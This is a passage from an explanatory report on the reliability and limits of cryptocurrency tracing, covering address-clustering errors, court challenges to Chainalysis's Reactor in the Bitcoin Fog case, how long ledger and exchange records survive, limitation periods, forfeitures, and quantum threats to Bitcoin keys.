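The method was wrong about only 1% of payments, but those errors led to dozens of detected collapses. There may have been more, because the researchers could detect a collapse only where they had labels.

Möser and Narayanan also tested a simplified version of the change rule that they attribute to Meiklejohn's 2013 study, without the manual checks that the rule's inventors had recommended. It produced a cluster of 298.4 million addresses containing 177 of the labelled services. Where both methods made a prediction, the predictions differed for about 2.3% of transactions. The outputs in those conflicting predictions differed in value by a total of 4.1 million bitcoin.

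An investigator who ignores change altogether avoids these mistakes but misses real connections, and so overlooks some of the money. With their improved clusters, the researchers found that 15 darknet markets had sent about 937,000 bitcoin to exchanges, 13.8% more than they found with the common-input rule alone.

### Following one chain for many steps

Clustering tries to group addresses across the whole ledger, but an investigator may only need to follow one sum through a peel chain. That means distinguishing the remainder from the amount peeled off at each step. *How to Peel a Million* (2022), by George Kappos, Haaroon Yousaf and colleagues, presents a method for doing this.

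At each step the analyst looks at the transactions that later spent the current transaction's outputs. If only one of them shares the current transaction's features, such as its format and how the software set its optional fields, the output it spent is probably the remainder, and the analyst moves on to that transaction. The researchers used these chains to check existing clusters as well as to extend them. If a chain connects transactions that the common-input rule had already grouped, the analyst has a second reason to believe that the group has one owner.

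The two reasons aren't completely independent, because both rely on how wallets behave. If the slice and the remainder both go to people who use the same popular software, the features can't be used to tell them apart.

Small errors add up over a long chain, as they do with guesses about Monero coins. An analyst who chose correctly 99.9% of the time would have about a 37% chance of getting all 1,000 independent choices right. This matters for peel chains like those the Bitfinex launderers used, although the agents in that case could check where the coins had gone using exchange records and, eventually, Lichtenstein's key file.

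Kappos and colleagues tested their approach on clusters from Chainalysis, a tracing company. This gave them far more ground truth than most academics have, but they were partly measuring agreement with the company's own judgement. A database seized from a service would be a better source of ground truth, because the service itself recorded which addresses it controlled.

### Training on one period and judging another

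Machine learning adds another problem, because a classifier can learn patterns that later disappear. The best-known demonstration is *Anti-Money Laundering in Bitcoin*, published in 2019 by Mark Weber and colleagues from IBM, MIT and Elliptic. They released a data set of 203,769 Bitcoin transactions from 49 periods about two weeks apart. Elliptic had labelled 4,545 of the transactions as illicit and 42,019 as licit, based on the type of entity behind them, and left the rest unlabelled.

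The researchers trained several classifiers on the first 34 periods and tested them on the last 15. A random forest did best overall, ahead of a graph convolutional network, which is a neural network that also learns from the connections between transactions. The random forest flagged about two-thirds of the illicit transactions, and about 95% of the labelled transactions it flagged were illicit.

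In the 43rd period, a large dark market suddenly closed, and all the classifiers did poorly from then on. The researchers retrained the random forest after every period, generously assuming that the correct labels would be available immediately, but it still couldn't reliably find the new illicit transactions. Few illicit transactions remained in each period after the closure, so the later scores are less certain than the earlier ones. But scores fell sharply for every method, which suggests that the classifiers had partly learned what that market's traffic looked like.

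A classifier can also fail on transactions older than those it was trained on. If an analyst trains one on ransomware payments from 2024 and applies it to darknet purchases from 2014, the old transactions may look nothing like the training examples. A good score on other payments from 2024 would not reveal this.

An analyst working years later has an advantage over someone trying to detect crime as it happens. If labels from 2014 have survived, the analyst can train and test a classifier on that year. Möser and Narayanan divided their data at random, without separating early transactions from later ones, because they assumed the analyst would have a complete copy of the ledger. This is a fair test for old transactions from periods with good labels, but it would exaggerate how well the classifier would work next year, when wallets and services may have changed. It also gives little evidence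 of how well the classifier works on an old service whose transactions nobody has labelled, because neither the training data nor the test data includes correct answers from it.

Weber and colleagues also classified transactions by type, so an analyst who correctly recognises a payment as illicit still has to find out who made it.

### A thousand false matches

The 95% figure from Elliptic's data depends on the base rate, the share of candidates that are true matches before any test. Almost one in ten of the labelled transactions was illicit. The base rate is much lower when an investigator is looking for one person's addresses among millions.

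Suppose a suspect controls 10 of 1,000,000 addresses, and an analyst's rule flags all 10 but also wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, or about 1,000 addresses. Each flagged address then has only about a 1% chance of belonging to the suspect. A 0.1% error rate therefore does not mean that each match is 99.9% certain.

Off-chain records can separate the 10 true matches from the 1,000 false ones. Suppose a seized server log shows the suspect's internet provider, and exchanges have customer files for all 1,010 flagged addresses. If one in a hundred unrelated customers used the same provider, about 10 false matches remain. A second record, perhaps a receipt with an email address from an unusual mail service, might fit only one in fifty of those by chance.

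| Stage | True matches | Expected false matches | Chance that a given match is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| All addresses | 10 | 999,990 | 0.001% |
| After the ledger rule | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| After the provider record | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| After the mail-service record | 10 | 0.2 | 98% |

The multiplication is valid only if the records are independent of the rule and of each other. Suppose the rule had favoured addresses active during the European evening, and the provider served only Europe. Far more than one in a hundred of the false matches would then share the provider, because the rule would already have selected for Europeans. The earlier doubt about TRM Labs' LastPass trace is the same kind of problem.

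A missing record must not count as a mismatch. If an exchange has deleted its records for five of ten true addresses, an analyst who discards every address without a record will lose those five.

Investigators usually begin with fewer than a million candidates. If they can follow stolen coins to 1,000 addresses that include all 10 true ones, the same rule produces only about one false match. In the court cases, agents began with a known theft or account and followed the coins from there, so they had relatively few people to consider when they turned to customer files.

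The law partly reflects the difference between a weak match and a strong one. Deuber and colleagues explain that under German law, an initial suspicion based on established facts can justify a request for customer data, even about third parties with some connection to the case. A home search requires a suspicion that points to a particular person and makes the crime probable, not merely possible. A 1% match might help investigators decide which files to request, but it falls far short of justifying a search. If they search anyway, a court may exclude what they find, depending on the country's rules.

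Elliptic later gave a small real example of such filtering. In 2024 it helped to release Elliptic2, a larger data set in which researchers classified whole groups of connected transactions. Elliptic reported that a model trained on these data had flagged 52 groups that ended in deposits at one exchange, and that the exchange had already linked the recipients in 14 of them to money laundering. Elliptic said the exchange had linked fewer than one in 10,000 of its accounts to money laundering, so a success rate of 14 in 52, or 27%, is far better than chance. The exchange's records didn't show whether the recipients in the other 38 groups were undiscovered launderers or innocent customers.

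### The challenge to Reactor in the Bitcoin Fog case

In *United States v. Sterlingov*, lawyers argued over error rates before a judge. Roman Sterlingov, a Swedish-Russian citizen, was involved in operating the mixer Bitcoin Fog from 2011 to 2021, according to the IRS's *Bitcoin Fog operator sentenced for money laundering conspiracy* (2024). As part of their case, prosecutors said that bitcoin from his Mt. Gox account had passed through several steps in 2011 and paid for Bitcoin Fog's internet domain.

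*Justice in the Shadows*, a strongly critical article from TFTC, disputes this trace. It argues that no clear path on the ledger connects Sterlingov's first identified address to the one that paid for the domain. It says that Chainalysis's program Reactor instead assigned a probability that he owned the address, using assumptions and information entered by its users. Even with an unbroken path, investigators would have to show that he still controlled the coins at each step, because the Mt. Gox account could identify him only at the beginning and he could have sold the coins along the way.

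The defence called Reactor "junk science" and produced a 41-page report by Jonelle Still, director of investigations at CipherTrace, a rival analytics company owned by Mastercard. Fortune (2024) reported that Still considered Chainalysis's attributions unverifiable and the government's investigation badly incomplete. She also pointed out that no standards body oversees such companies. As a competitor, CipherTrace had its own reasons to criticise Chainalysis, but it was also one of the few organisations with the data to do so.

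Sterlingov's lawyers also wanted an expert, Bryan Bishop, to inspect Reactor's source code. Chainalysis (2023), which was not a party to the case, filed a response with a proposed protective order for the code. The judge refused access, according to TFTC. The code could have shown whether Reactor applied its rules as Chainalysis claimed. The experts would also have needed addresses with known owners to measure how often the results were right.

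Under the Daubert standard, federal judges consider whether experts have tested a technique, whether others have reviewed and published it, whether it has a known or potential error rate, and whether the relevant scientific community accepts it. Money Laundering News notes that these factors are flexible, so a method doesn't have to satisfy all four. Norton Rose Fulbright's *When Blockchain Analytics Meet the Daubert Test* quotes a 2023 advisory committee note that judges should receive an estimate of the error rate "where possible".

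After hearings in June, July and August 2023, Judge Randolph Moss allowed the testimony. He set out his reasons on 29 February 2024 in *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2024). He accepted two of the defence's criticisms: not all of the rules used in the case had been peer reviewed, and Chainalysis did not centrally collect an error rate. But he found substantial evidence that Reactor was highly reliable and, if anything, more likely to leave out addresses than to include wrong ones. The defence could still challenge its accuracy before the jury.

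Moss also reasoned that people could check Reactor's clusters by hand against the public ledger, given enough time. That is true of the common-input rule, but a person who applies the rule by hand will repeat its mistakes, such as grouping strangers who took part in a CoinJoin. Reactor also uses rules based on identifiers that Chainalysis has associated with particular services, and the ledger alone can't confirm those associations.

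Outside records are a better check on an attribution. An exchange that answers a subpoena, for example, knows which addresses it controls. According to Conventus Law's *The Bitcoin Fog Case*, the court relied on the fact that legal process, leaked data and other tracing tools had corroborated Reactor's results, and that nobody had identified a false positive in extensive use.

How much such replies show about the error rate depends on how many there were and how investigators chose the addresses. If someone checks 1,000 randomly chosen attributions and finds no mistakes, they can be 95% confident that the true error rate is no higher than about 0.3%. In a cluster of 100,000 addresses, that rate would still mean about 300 wrong ones. Nobody can do this calculation for Reactor's past cases because there is no central count. Investigators also don't choose addresses at random, and a stranger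 whose address is in the wrong cluster may never find out and complain.

This doesn't make Moss's decision wrong. He had to decide whether the evidence was reliable enough for a jury to hear, and he found that it more likely than not was. The case also relied on other evidence, and independent evidence can make a case strong even when the cluster is imperfect, as in the invented example. But jurors still had no measured rate to show how many of Reactor's addresses were likely to be wrong.

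Deuber and colleagues propose making tracing evidence easier to question by having the analyst state every premise separately, including that a particular address is connected to the crime and that a particular person controls it. Each premise comes with questions for the other side to ask. This wouldn't supply an error rate, but a court could see whether the weakest step was the rule applied to the ledger or the label taken from outside it, rather than having to accept or reject the software's output as a whole.

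The jury convicted Sterlingov in March 2024, and in November he was sentenced to 150 months in prison (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Columbia, *Operator of ‘Bitcoin Fog’ Sentenced to More Than 12 Years in Prison*). He argued on appeal that prosecutors hadn't tied him to a crime in Washington and had relied on circumstantial forensic evidence, Keely (2025) reported in *Bitcoin Fog Operator Fights Conviction Over Venue, Evidence*. The appeal judges heard arguments in May 2026, mostly about whether Washington was the right place to try him. They also questioned the FBI's method of comparing internet addresses, which had no error rate either, according to Index.vn's *Bitcoin Fog Appeal Tests DOJ Theory*.

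On 25 September 2026 the appeals court upheld the conviction, finding the connection to Washington adequate and the forensic evidence sufficiently reliable (Keely, 2026, *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*). The ruling makes it harder for later defendants in that court to keep similar evidence from a jury. But it doesn't provide the missing measurements, and a different trace could still fail on its own facts.

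### Whether age helps accuracy

Waiting can improve a trace because the ledger keeps growing. Möser and Narayanan could confirm old change addresses only after their owners had spent from them again, and rules that compare transaction formats work only once both outputs have been spent. An analyst in 2026 therefore has more evidence about a 2014 payment than an analyst had at the time. Guilty pleas and seized records, such as the Silk Road database, can also turn a guess about an address into a confirmed label.

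Some ways of checking a tracing result disappear with time. Meiklejohn and colleagues could label services by dealing with them directly, but Möser and Narayanan note that nobody can collect this kind of ground truth retroactively. A researcher who doubts a label for a market that closed in 2013 can't open an account there, and a former employee who could have explained an odd transaction may have forgotten it or died. If one company mislabelled the market's address and others copied the label, a later analyst might also mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

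The year of a transaction also affects how easy it is to trace, regardless of how long the analyst has waited. Early Bitcoin payments were more often for round amounts, which makes their change easier to spot, but the software of the time offered fewer distinctive features to compare.

Age probably helps analysts find possible links more than it helps them rule out false ones. The ledger grows automatically and anyone can read it, but a confirmed label depends on a particular seizure or confession. If an old service left no database behind, an analyst in 2026 may have twelve more years of transactions to search but nobody who can confirm that the cluster is right.

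## What survives over the years and what is lost

A late trace can fail because evidence has disappeared. Bitcoin's ledger is close to permanent, but other ledgers keep less, although police often tell the public that evidence can't disappear from a blockchain. Avon and Somerset Police's *More than £1 million in criminal assets seized in cryptocurrency crackdown* (2026), which announced a forfeiture in England, quotes Detective Constable Anthony Davis calling the ledger "a permanent record of transactions". A late trace usually also needs records from outside the ledger, such as a customer file that an exchange may have deleted by then. Even a complete trace can come too late for a prosecution, or lead to coins that nobody can move.

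### Why Bitcoin's history persists

Thousands of computers, called full nodes, each hold a complete copy of Bitcoin's ledger, so no single company or government can delete the history.

An analyst doesn't have to trust whoever supplies the copy. Each block has an 80-byte header containing a digest that links it to the previous block and a digest of the block's own transactions. If an archive changes Ines's 2014 payment to the computer shop from 4 coins to 3, the transactions no longer match the digest in their header. If the archive alters the header too, the header no longer matches the digest in the next block, and so on up to the newest block. Anyone with the genuine headers can therefore detect the change, and a single unaltered copy is enough to preserve the history.

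A block's header contains a digest of the block's transactions, which can confirm that a copy of them is accurate. If every copy of the block were lost, the header would still prove that the block had existed, but nobody could work out from it who had paid whom.

Some Bitcoin nodes delete old blocks. Nakamoto suggested in 2008 that nodes could discard spent transactions to save disk space, and the standard software has offered a related option, called pruning, since 2015. A pruned node downloads and checks every block, then keeps only the headers, the most recent blocks and a list of unspent coins. If Ines has never spent her change, the list still shows 1 coin at address C and the block in which it arrived, but not that the coin came from A and B. Once the shop has spent the 4 coins it received at S, the list no longer shows that payment either. An analyst can't trace old payments with a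 pruned node, but can get the deleted blocks from a full node.

### What Ethereum's nodes may delete

Ethereum's developers have considered making it normal to delete old blocks. In *EIP-4444*, Kadianakis, lightclient and Stokes (2021) proposed that nodes stop sending each other blocks more than a year old and be free to delete them. The old data took up more than 400 gigabytes, and a node doesn't need it to check new blocks. They called preserving the history fundamental, but left the job to outside archives and conceded that these might lack an incentive to do it. In the proposal's discussion thread, one commenter complained that it removed a feature without offering a solution. A representative of Protocol Labs offered to help store the whole history on two decentralised storage networks.

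So far the developers have adopted only part of the idea. Garnett's *Partial history expiry announcement* (2025) reports that since 8 July 2025, all the programs that people use to run an Ethereum node can run without the contents of blocks from before the Merge, the September 2022 change to how the network agrees on new blocks. Dropping them frees 300 to 500 gigabytes. The activation plan in Ethereum Improvement Proposals, the network's catalogue of technical proposals, allows the programs to drop this history but doesn't require it. The developers' *EIP-4444 Implementation Plan* set no date for the next phase, a rolling window in which each block would become deletable as it aged. The original proposal is now marked "stagnant".

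Nodes are already allowed to delete the blocks from Ethereum's first seven years, which include the DAO theft and every Tornado Cash withdrawal that Béres and colleagues studied. These blocks are still available from the sources Garnett lists, which are institutional archives, torrents and nodes that choose to keep everything. Old transactions will become unreadable only if all of them fail. Ordinary nodes keep the block headers, so anyone can check an archived block against them.

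A more immediate risk is that an analyst will misread a gap in the data. Kadianakis and colleagues warn that a node without old data can't distinguish a requested block that never existed from one that is too old. Some searches of past activity would omit the missing years, and an analyst who didn't know this might conclude that an address had been inactive in 2016.

Old balances are harder to get than old transactions, because an ordinary Ethereum node keeps only the current balance of each account. Garnett notes that finding a past balance requires a specialised node, called an archive node. This matters in cases like the DAO theft, where a program moved the money. The blocks contain the instruction that started the program but don't list every transfer it then made, so an analyst has to run the program again with the balances of that moment. Wahrstätter, Wedderburn and Sieka (2026) note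 that Ethereum sets no minimum for how far back nodes must be able to reconstruct recent balances. They propose about 36 days, so that nodes can recover from a disagreement over the newest blocks. A period that short would be of little use to an investigator.

### Data that expires after 18 days

Ethereum is designed to keep some data only temporarily. Many people now use rollups, separate networks that process transactions cheaply and post them to Ethereum in compressed batches. Rollups used to post these batches as ordinary transaction data, which became part of Ethereum's blocks. In March 2024, an upgrade specified in EIP-4844 gave them a cheaper option called a blob, which nodes have to keep for only about 18 days. Ethereum permanently stores a short cryptographic fingerprint of each blob, which can be used to check whether a copy is genuine.

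If Ines paid someone on a rollup on 1 May 2024, ordinary nodes could delete the blob containing her payment from about 19 May. A record of the payment would probably survive, because the rollup's operator, computers that follow the rollup and public blob archives may have copies. But an investigator in 2034 would need one of them to have kept its copy for ten years. If the rollup was small and closed in 2026, perhaps none of them will have done so.

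### Payments that never reach the ledger

An exchange normally records transfers between two of its customers only in its private database. If it loses or deletes that database, investigators cannot recover those transfers from even a full copy of Bitcoin's ledger.

Payment channels, which form the Lightning Network on top of Bitcoin, also keep most payments off the ledger. Suppose Ines and a café owner lock 5 coins in a shared address. Each time she buys something, both sign a new division of the 5 coins but don't broadcast it. After 300 purchases, they close the channel with a transaction that pays 2 coins to Ines and 3 to the café. The ledger shows only the opening and the closing. An analyst can tell that something happened in between, but not whether it was one payment or 300. Ines can also pay a stranger through a chain of channels, in which each intermediary normally knows only its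 immediate neighbours.

| Information | What ordinary nodes keep | Who may have the rest years later |
|---|---|---|
| Old Bitcoin transactions | Everything on a full node; headers and unspent coins on a pruned one | Any full node |
| Ethereum transactions before September 2022 | Headers and current balances, if the owner deletes the rest | Archives, torrents and nodes that keep everything |
| Rollup transactions in blobs | A fingerprint, after about 18 days | The rollup's operator and followers, blob archives |
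| Transfers inside an exchange | Nothing | The exchange |
| Payments in a channel | The opening and closing transactions | The participants' devices |

Anyone could have copied the data in the top three rows of the table, because the network published it. The network never published the data in the last two rows, so its survival depends on a few people who had their own reasons to keep or delete it.

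### Evidence that someone has to capture live

The ledger never records network addresses, but strangers can see them for a few seconds while a payment spreads. When Ines sends a payment in 2014, her wallet passes it to a few nodes, which pass it to others. A listener connected to thousands of nodes can note which one announced the payment first and infer that it came from there or nearby. An analyst who downloads the 2014 blocks in 2026 will see only the network address of whoever supplies them, which is unrelated to Ines.

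Even a log from 2014 would usually identify only an internet connection. Investigators would still need the internet provider's records to learn which customer had that address at that minute, because providers often reassign addresses or share one among many customers. An EU directive once required providers to keep such records for between six months and two years, but the EU's Court of Justice struck it down in April 2014, and national rules have differed since then. The US has no such general requirement. Investigators were fortunate that Zhong's provider could show that he had used the same address for more than four years.

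Replaced transactions are also easy to lose. A sender whose payment is still unconfirmed can often issue a new version with a higher fee. The wallet usually takes the extra fee out of the change, so comparing the two versions tends to reveal which output is the change. But only one version enters a block, and the other survives only if someone monitoring the network at the time saved it.

### How long exchanges keep customer files

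In the US, exchanges count as money transmitters, and Treasury rules made under the Bank Secrecy Act require them to keep certain records for five years. For a transfer of $3,000 or more, these include the sender's name and address, the amount and the date. New York requires businesses with its virtual-currency licence to keep their books for seven years. These are minimum periods, and an American exchange may keep records longer, subject to privacy law and its own policies. A file from 2014 may therefore still exist, but an investigator can't know without asking the exchange.

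EU rules also require exchanges to keep records for five years, but the period starts when the business relationship ends. Directive 2015/849, which member states had to extend to exchanges by January 2020, covers both identity documents and transaction records. When the period ends, the exchange must delete the personal data unless national law provides otherwise. Member states may allow or require exchanges to keep the data for up to five more years. A regulation that applies from July 2027 keeps the five-year period.

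Suppose Ines kept the change from her 2014 purchase until 2020, then sold it through an exchange in an EU country that hasn't extended the period.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2020 | Ines opens an account at the exchange and shows her passport |
| April 2020 | She sends 1 coin from C to the exchange's address E and sells it |
| 30 June 2020 | She closes the account |
| 30 June 2025 | The five years end, and the exchange deletes her file |
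| February 2026 | Police seize a server which shows that the shop at S sold stolen computers |

In February 2026 the police can follow the coins from S back to A and B, and from there to C and E, as easily as they could have in 2020. They know which exchange received the coin and when. The exchange can perhaps confirm that it assigned E to a customer, but the police are eight months too late to find out which one. A better clustering method would not recover the customer's identity.

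The exchange paid Ines by bank transfer, so its bank may still have a record with her name on it. The exchange is still that bank's customer, so the five-year retention period may not have begun for the bank's copy. The police would look for a payment in April 2020 that matches the price of one coin minus the fee. If the exchange sent thousands of payments that month, several might fit. The exchange may also have kept part of its own record for longer because of tax and accounting rules.

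Deletion of exchange records affects old sales much more than coins that the holder has kept. If Ines had sold nothing until 2024, the exchange would have opened her file that year, and she might still be its customer when the police called in 2026. In the Zhong case, the theft was in 2012, but the exchange account that exposed him dated from 2017 and the sale from 2019. In the Bitfinex case, the deposit into Lichtenstein's own account came almost exactly five years before Janczewski swore his statement. If the exchange had applied a strict five-year limit from the date of each transaction, it would have deleted its record of that deposit about a week after the statement, though the agents had already collected it.

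### When it is too late to prosecute

US prosecutors must bring charges for most federal crimes within five years of the offence (18 U.S.C. § 3282). Some crimes have longer limits, including ten years for fraud that affects a bank. The period normally starts when the crime is complete, not when the authorities discover it. A thief who stays hidden for five years can therefore escape prosecution for the theft, although the period does not run for someone who flees from justice. A court can also suspend the period for up to three years while prosecutors wait for evidence from another country.

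Prosecutors can often get around the limit by charging a more recent crime. Each transfer that a thief makes to disguise stolen coins may be a new offence of money laundering with its own five-year limit, and the limit for a laundering conspiracy generally doesn't start running while the conspiracy continues. The Bitfinex hack happened in August 2016, so the general limit for hacking charges ran out about six months before agents arrested Lichtenstein and Morgan, but the laundering had continued for years. This may help explain why prosecutors charged laundering and not the hack, though they may also have had better evidence of the laundering.

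Civil forfeiture, in which the government sues for the property itself, has a separate deadline, set by a customs statute, section 1621 of title 19. The government must sue within five years of discovering the offence or two years of discovering that the property was involved in it, whichever ends later. If agents learn of a theft in 2020 and discover in 2024 that certain coins came from it, the government has until 2026. Time during which the property is concealed or absent from the country does not count, so concealment does extend this deadline.

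Congress wrote the provision for physical goods, and its application to coins is debatable. A holder could argue that coins on a public ledger were never concealed. The government could reply that a visible balance is not much use to a court if nobody knows who controls the address. The date of discovery may also be disputed, because some courts ask when the government should have discovered the offence. In the case of Individual X, the government had held Silk Road's database since 2013 but found the missing transactions only in 2020. Someone with a good claim to the coins might have argued that the five years had ended in 2018. Individual X agreed to the forfeiture, so had no reason to raise the point.

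### How Zhong was convicted after ten years

On 4 November 2022, Zhong pleaded guilty to a wire fraud he committed in September 2012. The five-year limit for prosecuting that offence would ordinarily have expired in September 2017, more than two years before the joint spend that exposed him. Even a ten-year limit would have expired about six weeks before the plea, unless prosecutors had filed the charge earlier.

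In its announcements of the plea and the sentence, the IRS mentions neither the five-year limit on prosecution nor a waiver of it. Zhong most likely gave up the limit as a defence. The US Supreme Court held in *Musacchio v. United States* (2016) that the limit doesn't remove a court's power to hear a case and is a defence that matters only if the defendant raises it. A defendant who pleads guilty under an agreement can choose not to raise it.

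Zhong had reasons to admit the old fraud. His later transfers and mixing were recent enough for prosecutors to charge as money laundering, and the agents had the coins and his notes. By admitting the fraud, he faced a single count with a maximum sentence of 20 years. The terms of the plea bargain would explain his decision, but the announcements don't give them.

Zhong would probably have had a strong defence if he had contested a charge based only on the 2012 theft. His conviction therefore doesn't establish that prosecutors can hold criminals accountable "no matter how long it takes", the warning that the IRS reported US Attorney Damian Williams gave at the sentencing.

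### Why the coins went through the Ulbricht case

The government took Zhong's property in two separate cases. The IRS doesn't explain the division, but the amounts suggest that it depended on what prosecutors could trace to the marketplace. In the Ulbricht case, they asked for the 51,352 bitcoin that they could trace there. In Zhong's own case, they took about 328 more bitcoin, $661,900 in cash, some gold and silver bars, and his 80% share of a Memphis company that owned real estate. The preliminary order in his case described the property it covered as specific property and substitute assets. Substitute assets are things a court may take in place of criminal proceeds that it can't reach.

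Prosecutors had a good procedural reason to use the older case for the traceable coins. Under rule 32.2(e) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, a court can amend a forfeiture order "at any time" to add property that the order already covered but that the government found later. Ulbricht had been convicted in 2015, and his forfeiture order covered the proceeds of Silk Road. The prosecutors therefore didn't need a new lawsuit with its own deadline, and the forfeiture didn't depend on convicting Zhong.

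The government also had a stronger claim to the coins than Zhong did. Under federal law, the government's title to property forfeited in a drug case like Ulbricht's dates from the moment of the crime. People who acquired the property later can keep it only in limited circumstances, for instance if they bought it without reason to suspect its origin. Zhong had stolen the coins rather than bought them, and they were already forfeitable when he took them.

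Prosecutors filed the motion in the Ulbricht case on 7 November 2022, three days after Zhong's plea. The court made its final order on 7 February 2023, five weeks before the final order in Zhong's own case. The Ulbricht case, which had begun seven years before agents searched Zhong's house, covered 99.4% of the bitcoin forfeited from him.

### A British forfeiture without a new conviction

The British forfeiture that Davis was announcing is much smaller. A court took 20.21 bitcoin, other cryptocurrency and the money in a bank account, together worth £1,032,487.86. Avon and Somerset Police say officers traced the assets to darknet marketplaces that operated from 2016 to 2019 and have since closed. The holder, whom the police don't name, had an earlier conviction for money laundering and has died.

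Under the UK's Proceeds of Crime Act, a court can forfeit property if it is satisfied that the property came from unlawful conduct. It doesn't have to convict anyone, so the case can continue after the holder dies. Since April 2024, courts have also been able to freeze a cryptocurrency wallet while the police investigate.

Davis credits the permanence of the ledger, and the police did need it seven to ten years after the payments. But they probably didn't need it to identify the holder, who already had a conviction. Investigators who start with a known person's wallet can trace coins back to their source without asking an exchange for an old customer file. They do need to know which addresses belonged to the marketplaces, and the police don't explain how they knew. That information could have come from the marketplaces' seized servers, or from labels that a tracing company had collected while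 the sites were open.

### Lost keys and the Irish coins

Irish authorities knew who owned the coins and had a court order to take them, but for years they didn't have the keys. Clifton Collins, a cannabis grower, bought about 6,000 bitcoin in 2011 and 2012. He divided them among 12 wallets and kept the keys on paper in a fishing rod case at a house he rented. According to The Irish Times' *Gardaí open €30m bitcoin virtual wallet* (2026), the case disappeared either in a break-in, as Collins claimed, or when someone cleared out the house after his arrest.

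The Criminal Assets Bureau, the Irish agency that confiscates the proceeds of crime, seized the wallets in 2019, when they were worth €53 million. CryptoPotato's *Irish Police Recover $35M Bitcoin From Drug Dealer’s Lost Wallet* describes the forfeiture order as effectively unenforceable without the keys. Collins surrendered another €1 million in bitcoin whose keys he still had. The bureau meanwhile waited for better technology.

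The police confirmed on 24 March 2026 that they had moved 500 bitcoin out of one of the wallets that day. Garda Síochána's *Seizure of €30 million cryptocurrency* (2026) reports that the bureau used technical expertise and "decryption resources" from Europol, the EU's police agency, to gain access to a wallet containing 500 bitcoin. The statement doesn't name Collins, but The Irish Times understood that the wallet was one of his 12, and the analytics company Arkham had labelled it "Clifton Collins: Lost Keys".

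BTC-ECHO's *Neuer Durchbruch im Bitcoin-Krimi um ein Millionen-Drogenvermögen* later reported that the authorities had opened a third wallet, which brought the total to 1,500 bitcoin and left 4,500 out of reach. The Irish police confirmed only the first 500 in their March statement.

Nobody has published how the investigators got into the wallets. They may have found another copy of the keys, or an encrypted wallet file whose password they could guess. The keys may instead have been predictable, like LuBian's. The mention of decryption suggests an encrypted file or device, but that is only a guess. If each wallet had its own password, that could also explain why they were opened one at a time. The known facts don't suggest that anyone can calculate a properly random private key from the ledger.

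Time can help investigators open an encrypted file, since they can keep trying passwords as computers get faster, whereas waiting doesn't recover a lost sheet of paper. The rising price of bitcoin gave them a reason to continue. By March 2026 the 12 wallets were worth about €360 million, almost seven times their value at the seizure.

If the paper with the keys from the fishing rod case still exists, whoever has it can spend the remaining coins despite the state's claim to them. The transfer would appear on the ledger within minutes, and the bureau could trace the coins from there but couldn't reverse the transfer.

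## What future code-breaking could reveal

Nobody today can calculate a properly random private key from a public ledger, but a large enough quantum computer could. Quantum computers use quantum-mechanical effects to solve certain mathematical problems far faster than ordinary computers can. No existing one is nearly big enough, so the evidence comes from mathematics, protocol designs and engineering estimates rather than actual cases.

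### Harvest now, decrypt later

An eavesdropper can store encrypted data today and read it once somebody breaks the encryption. Security researchers call this "harvest now, decrypt later". With email or bank traffic, the eavesdropper has to intercept the data in transit and keep it for years. But *Harvest Now Decrypt Later* (Mascelli and Rodden, 2025), a US Federal Reserve staff paper, points out that anyone who sets up a full Bitcoin node receives a copy of the whole ledger. With a public ledger, therefore, nobody has to intercept the data secretly or store it in advance. Someone who first takes an interest in 2040 can still download the record of payments made in 2026.

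Mascelli and Rodden use a rule called Mosca's theorem to judge whether data will be exposed too early. Let X be the number of years the data must stay secret, Y the years until a network has switched to quantum-resistant cryptography, and Z the years until a capable quantum computer exists. The last payment under the old cryptography happens in year Y and must stay secret until year X + Y, so some data will be exposed too early if X + Y is greater than Z. In their example, X is ten, Y is two and Z is five. A faster switch would then reduce the number of later payments exposed this way, but it couldn't protect a payment made today, which must stay secret for ten years when the quantum computer is only five years away.

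The paper finds no adequate protection for data already on a ledger. It uses Bitcoin as its example, but concedes that Bitcoin's visible transaction data isn't at risk because everyone can already read it. The warning that hidden data will one day appear in plain text applies much better to privacy coins.

### Theft is a separate problem

A private key is a very large number. A wallet computes the matching public key by adding a fixed point on an elliptic curve to itself that many times. An ordinary computer can do this quickly but cannot feasibly reverse it. Reversing it is called the discrete logarithm problem, and in 1994 Peter Shor published a quantum algorithm that solves it.

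Hash functions, which turn data into short digests, and symmetric encryption, which uses the same secret key to lock and unlock data, are much less vulnerable to quantum computers. The best general quantum attack on them, Grover's algorithm, cuts a search through 2<sup>256</sup> possibilities to about 2<sup>128</sup> steps, which is still far too many to carry out.

Someone who could solve discrete logarithms could derive private keys from public ones and steal the coins they control. More than 1.7 million bitcoin are held in an early format that displays the public key, according to *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026), a paper written mostly by researchers at Google Quantum AI. Stealing those coins would not amount to tracing past transactions, because a private key contains no name and Bitcoin's past flows are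 already public.

Such thefts could make Bitcoin harder to trace. If a thief broke a thousand old keys and spent all the coins in one transaction, the common-input rule would wrongly group a thousand strangers together. Analysts could no longer assume that a new transaction from an old address was made by its owner. Possession of a key would also be weaker evidence of ownership, as it already is for LuBian's weak wallets.

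A quantum computer could still help identify Bitcoin users by decrypting data from outside the ledger. A recording of a customer's connection to an exchange might contain both a name and a deposit address. This would be harvesting, because someone would have had to capture the connection at the time.

### How large a machine it would take

Quantum computers store information in qubits, which make frequent errors. Engineers plan to combine many of these physical qubits into each reliable "logical" qubit. A computation's running time depends mainly on the number of Toffoli gates, which are basic operations on three qubits. Designers can usually save qubits by using more gates, or the reverse.

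Babbush and colleagues published two new estimates for breaking secp256k1, the 256-bit curve that Bitcoin and Ethereum use, and compared them with earlier work by Litinski and by Chevignard and colleagues. *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (2026) cites a later estimate by Initio Intelligence that requires far fewer gates.

| Estimate for one 256-bit key | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates |
|---|---|---|
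| Litinski | More than 2,200 | About 200 million |
| Chevignard and colleagues | About 1,100 | More than 100 billion |
| Babbush and colleagues, fewer qubits | 1,200 | 90 million |
| Babbush and colleagues, fewer gates | 1,450 | 70 million |
| Initio Intelligence | 1,380 to 2,022 | 24.9 to 28.2 million |

The number of qubits needed depends heavily on the assumed hardware. In *Resource analysis of Shor's elliptic curve algorithm with an improved quantum adder*, Gu, Ye and colleagues (2025) estimate that a machine laid out as a flat grid would need about 4,300 logical qubits to break the P-256 curve. They describe P-256 as the basis of Bitcoin's security, but Bitcoin uses a different curve of the same size.

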